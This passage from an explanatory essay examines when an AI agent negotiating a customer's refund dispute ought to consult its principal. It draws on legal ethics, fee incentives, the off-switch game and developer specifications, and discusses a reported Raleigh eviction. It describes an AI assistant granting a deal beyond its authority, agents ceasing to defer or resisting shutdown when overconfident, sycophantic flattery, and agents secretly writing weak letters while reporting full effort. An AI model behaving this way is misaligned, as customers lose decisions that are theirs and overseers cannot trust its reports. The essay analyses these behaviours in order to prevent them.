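| It offers less and sets a deadline or calls the offer final | Asks at once |
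| Any offer comes with conditions, such as confidentiality | Asks at once |
| New evidence changes what the claim is worth | Asks whether the $350 still stands |
| The situation isn't on this list, and the next step is hard to undo | Asks at once |

The condition attached to this grant requires the agent to ask about the $400 offer even if it is 95% sure that there is no catering claim. Asking will sometimes waste $10, but it protects the customer if the agent is overconfident and the true probability is, say, 80%.

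A lawyer who ignores the rules risks losing the right to practise, and disbarment is the maximum penalty under Georgia's version. But an agent has no career to lose, so the harness has to enforce the agent's limits, for example by blocking any message that accepts a deal outside the grant.

### Who gains from fighting on

Even a lawyer who follows the rules can have a financial interest in the client's decision. Suppose a client pays by the hour, and a trial would bring in $45,000 on average but cost $8,000 in legal fees. If the defendant offers $40,000, the client should settle, because a trial would bring in only $5,000 more on average, which is less than the fees. But the lawyer would earn $8,000 more by going to trial.

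Now suppose the lawyer works for a contingency fee of one-third of whatever the client recovers, and the defendant offers $30,000. A trial would add $15,000 on average. The client would keep $10,000 of that, so the client should refuse the offer. The lawyer would get $5,000 for $8,000 worth of work, so the lawyer would do better by settling.

Hourly fees give lawyers a reason to settle too late, and contingency fees give them a reason to settle too early. These incentives can be weak, because a busy lawyer may gain nothing from extra hours and lawyers who serve their clients badly can lose future business. The New York study that found settlements close to expected trial awards looked at contingent-fee cases, so there is no clear sign that those clients did badly on average.

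George Downs and David Rocke described a more dangerous incentive in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). They treated a political leader as the public's agent, who decides whether to start, continue or end a war. A leader who expects to lose office after any defeat loses little more if the defeat gets worse. Fighting on gives the leader a small chance of victory and political survival, while the public suffers most of the additional harm. Threatening to remove leaders who lose wars may discourage them from starting reckless ones, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue.

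The same thing would happen to a refund agent whose score counts only full recovery. Suppose the company offers $400, and the alternative is a lawsuit with a 10% chance of winning $600 at a cost of $120. The customer would lose an average of $60 by suing, so refusing the offer leaves them $460 worse off on average. But the agent scores zero if it settles and has a 10% chance of success if it sues.

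A language model earns no fees and holds no office, but its training rewards and instructions could create similar incentives:

| Human incentive | What could reproduce it in an agent | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee | Rewards for long, thorough-looking work | Continues too long |
| Contingency fee | Full credit for any refund, minus a penalty for each step | Accepts $20 to finish quickly |
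| A leader who can't survive defeat | Credit only for the full $600, with no charge for the customer's costs | Refuses good offers |

The business model can also matter, because a company that charges per token earns more from long disputes, while one that sells a flat subscription saves money when its agents give up early.

There is more evidence that instructions can make an agent hold out instead of settling than that training does. In Chen and colleagues' simulated mediations, telling every party to compete was enough to prevent most agreements. An instruction like "Don't come back without the full $600" could easily lead an otherwise reasonable agent to risk a good offer for the full amount. To test for a training effect, a developer could train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare the offers they accept on identical case files.

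### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, examines why an agent would let a person overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether it should go ahead. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose the agent is considering suing over the deposit. It thinks there is a 70% chance that suing would leave the customer $200 better off, and a 30% chance that the customer still hopes to hold a wedding at the hall, in which case suing would leave them $300 worse off.

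| Choice | Average value to the customer |
|---|---|
| Drop the claim | $0 |
| Sue without asking | $50 |
| Let the customer decide | $140 |

Asking is worth $140 because the customer allows the lawsuit in the 70% of cases where it helps and stops it in the others. This is $90 more than suing without asking, which equals the expected loss from guessing wrong (30% of $300). The off-switch game therefore gives the same answer as the rule for when to ask does when the cost of interrupting is zero.

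Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot has an incentive to defer to a human if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational. If the agent were certain that suing would help, it would gain nothing by asking first.

One objection is that the agent's reason to defer disappears as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. Similarly, Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown instruction if its designers have given it a mistaken model of what people want.

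Another objection is that people make mistakes. If the customer gives the wrong answer one time in five, asking is still worth $94, which is much better than suing without asking. But if they are wrong more than about 39% of the time, the agent does better by ignoring them. An agent that thinks poorly of its principal's judgement therefore has a reason to stop asking. It may also mistake a customer's anger at the company for poor judgement.

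The human may also lack information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that the human knows the value of the robot's action and the robot doesn't. In the deposit case, the customer knows about the wedding, but the agent has read the contract. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, shows that a robot with private information can have a reason to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. The agent can address this by including the relevant facts in its question, such as "Shall I sue? It would cost about $120, we have a 60% chance of winning, and the company may refuse future bookings."

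The game gives designers a good reason to keep an agent uncertain about what its principal wants. But it doesn't show that a language model trained in the usual way will reason like the robot in the game, so the agent still needs a firm limit on what it may accept.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, and that Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as posing a question and continuing with other work or making choices that are easy to reverse. It also says Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. In a situation close to that of the fourteenth letter, where more and more activity is building up around a question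 that is already settled, Claude may bring the work to an orderly close or seek a person's attention.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, to ask clarifying questions where appropriate and to control side effects. It also called for a scope of autonomy, an understanding between the user and the agent about what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Each scope was supposed to have an expiry point, after which the agent would stop unless the user renewed it. In the deposit dispute, for example, the agent's permission to write to the company could expire after three weeks.

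OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026, under which models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a new principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions new guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. If the customer has accepted partial refunds before, that suggests they would accept $400, but it doesn't authorise the agent to accept for them.

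Anthropic's document mainly has the model weigh the cost of a pause against the harm it might prevent, whereas OpenAI's 2025 version put more weight on limits agreed beforehand. An agent following either should ask before it accepts a final deal that nobody has authorised. Both are less helpful when the customer would probably but not certainly accept an offer, because neither specifies how sure the agent must be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the updated spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and therefore teach little about difficult cases.

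Unlike a lawyer, each company also sets limits that its customers can't remove. According to *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and not to pursue the goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. So an agent that thinks a court ruling would help other customers should tell the customer, but shouldn't refuse the $400 for that reason.

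### How often agents ask

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed the use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

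On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops were to request approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction.

These figures come from one company's product, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons. They also come mainly from programming, where a user can usually undo a bad change. Watching and interrupting works less well in a dispute, because by the time the customer notices a bad email, the company has read it. An agent that asks often may also ask the wrong questions. It could offer the customer ten choices of wording and then accept the $400 without asking.

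### Too many questions

People who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But after approving ninety harmless requests in a row, a person will find it hard to read the next one closely.

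The cost of asking a customer a question includes the attention it takes from later questions. Suppose the agent asks the customer to approve 20 emails, one of which wrongly admits that the customer never phoned. The customer would have a 90% chance of noticing the mistake if they saw only that email, but a 30% chance if they had to read all 20. If the admission destroys a claim worth $240, the 19 extra questions add $144 to the expected loss, on top of $190 worth of the customer's time.

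Check-ins should generally be few and well chosen. The agent can handle routine letters within an agreed limit, cover them in one weekly report, and ask the customer separately before filing a lawsuit, making a public statement or agreeing to a final deal. A harness can make those questions look different from the weekly report, so that the customer doesn't approve a lawsuit by habit.

### When the customer wants to fight

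Check-ins are based on the assumption that the principal will make a better decision than the agent. Dan, for example, can't bear to have written three letters for nothing, so he may order the agent to send a fourth even when it has correctly calculated that the letter isn't worth sending. The matplotlib agent's operator created a different problem by telling it to respond without asking, which meant there was no real check-in.

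The agent can't overrule Dan, because the money and the time are his, but it can ask him in a way that doesn't encourage escalation. "We've sent three letters and they still won't pay. Shall we keep fighting?" puts past effort first and makes stopping sound like defeat. A better question includes how likely another letter is to work, what it would cost and what the alternatives are, including dropping the claim. The agent should still mention the three refusals, as evidence about the company.

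The lawyers' rules also limit what a client can order. A lawyer can't help with fraud, and may withdraw after a fundamental disagreement with the client that they can't resolve. An agent should likewise obey an instruction to send a slightly wasteful letter but refuse to forge a phone record. For instructions between these extremes, it can tell the customer plainly why it thinks a step is a mistake and ask them to confirm.

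Customers may prefer an agent that tells them they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across eleven models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model.

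Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. A developer that trains agents on customers' ratings could therefore reward reports that make disputes harder to settle. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, and conflicts between friends differ from disputes with a company. But a customer who reads "the company is clearly stalling" before the $400 offer will probably find the offer harder to accept. The agent should put the company's best argument in the same report, as Babcock and colleagues had students list the weaknesses in their own cases.

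### Stopping without saying so

An agent can also take the decision away from its principal by secretly making less effort. If it doubts the customer's story about the phone call, for example, it might write a weak letter that leaves out the best argument, then report that the company refused. The customer would think the claim had failed on its merits and wouldn't know to find another agent or write the letter themselves.

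Under the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's comments on the rules for lawyers, a lawyer may not withhold information to serve the lawyer's own interest or convenience, and a lawyer who can't continue is supposed to withdraw, not lose the case on purpose. Likewise, an agent that doubts a customer's claim should tell the customer, "I couldn't find any record of the call, so I'm not willing to tell the company that you made it." If the agent instead holds back and reports full effort, the customer gets less warning than from the silent stops in Liu and colleagues' abstention tests, where the lack of a report could at least alert the customer.

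The customer can ask to see the letters, but may not recognise a weak one. A developer can detect the problem more easily by giving the agent pairs of equally strong claims, one from a sympathetic customer and the other from an unpleasant one, and comparing how often it wins for each.

### A promise the landlord disowned

A case from Raleigh, North Carolina, in November 2026 shows what can happen when an agent's authority is unclear. Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments, owed $3,934 in rent. *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) reports that the complex emailed her on 8 November to ask when she could pay, and she proposed the end of the month. The reply, which the local broadcaster WRAL reviewed, read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works."

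Mack received an eviction notice on 16 November and had to leave on 19 November, as Sarnowski (2026) also reports in *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted*. The agreed date was eleven days later. When she complained, a leasing agent allegedly told her that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake.

Landymore (2026), in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, adds that the complex had told residents in December 2025 that the assistant could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Its messages were normally labeled as AI, but the ones Mack received weren't. They were signed in the name of the complex and mentioned a hole in her bathroom ceiling, so she assumed someone in the office had written them.

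The explanation about Olivia comes from Mack's account of what an employee said. DRMahfouz notes that the company hadn't confirmed it or said whether the assistant had authority to grant extensions. It was also unclear whether eviction proceedings had already begun when the email arrived, and whether the exchange created an enforceable agreement. Mack tried to challenge the eviction at the county courthouse on the day she had to leave, but she lost her home and moved into a hotel.

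If the employee's account is right, there were two chances to prevent this. The assistant could have checked with staff before agreeing to a date, or the harness could have blocked the agreement. Staff could also have read the correspondence before going ahead with the eviction, a point state senator Jim Burgin made to WRAL. Burgin has proposed a law that would require companies to disclose when people are dealing with an AI. That disclosure would have given Mack a reason to check with the office, but it wouldn't have shown whether the assistant had authority to grant the extension.

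In American law, the doctrine of apparent authority can bind a company to a deal its agent had no permission to make, if the company's own conduct gave the other party good reason to think the agent had permission. Sending a tenant to an assistant with questions about rent might be such conduct, though answering questions isn't the same as changing payment dates. Software isn't normally an agent in the legal sense, so a court might have to reach the same result on other legal grounds. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, but that ruling doesn't bind a court in North Carolina.

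Holding companies to what their agents promise makes good economic sense. If a landlord could disown any deal its AI made, it could keep the agreements that suited it and cancel the rest, while tenants acted on all of them. The company is also the only party that can see the assistant's instructions and restrict its tools. The argument against strict liability is that it would let people trick an assistant into absurd promises, such as a year's free rent. A reasonable test is whether an ordinary person would have believed the offer, and a three-week extension passes it easily.

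The customer's agent could face the same problem if an AI assistant at the company writes that the company will pay the $400. Before the customer gives up any claims, the agent should ask someone with authority to settle to confirm the offer. The company has as much reason to know whether the customer's agent may accept, so an agent that needs approval should say so before the company starts arranging the payment.
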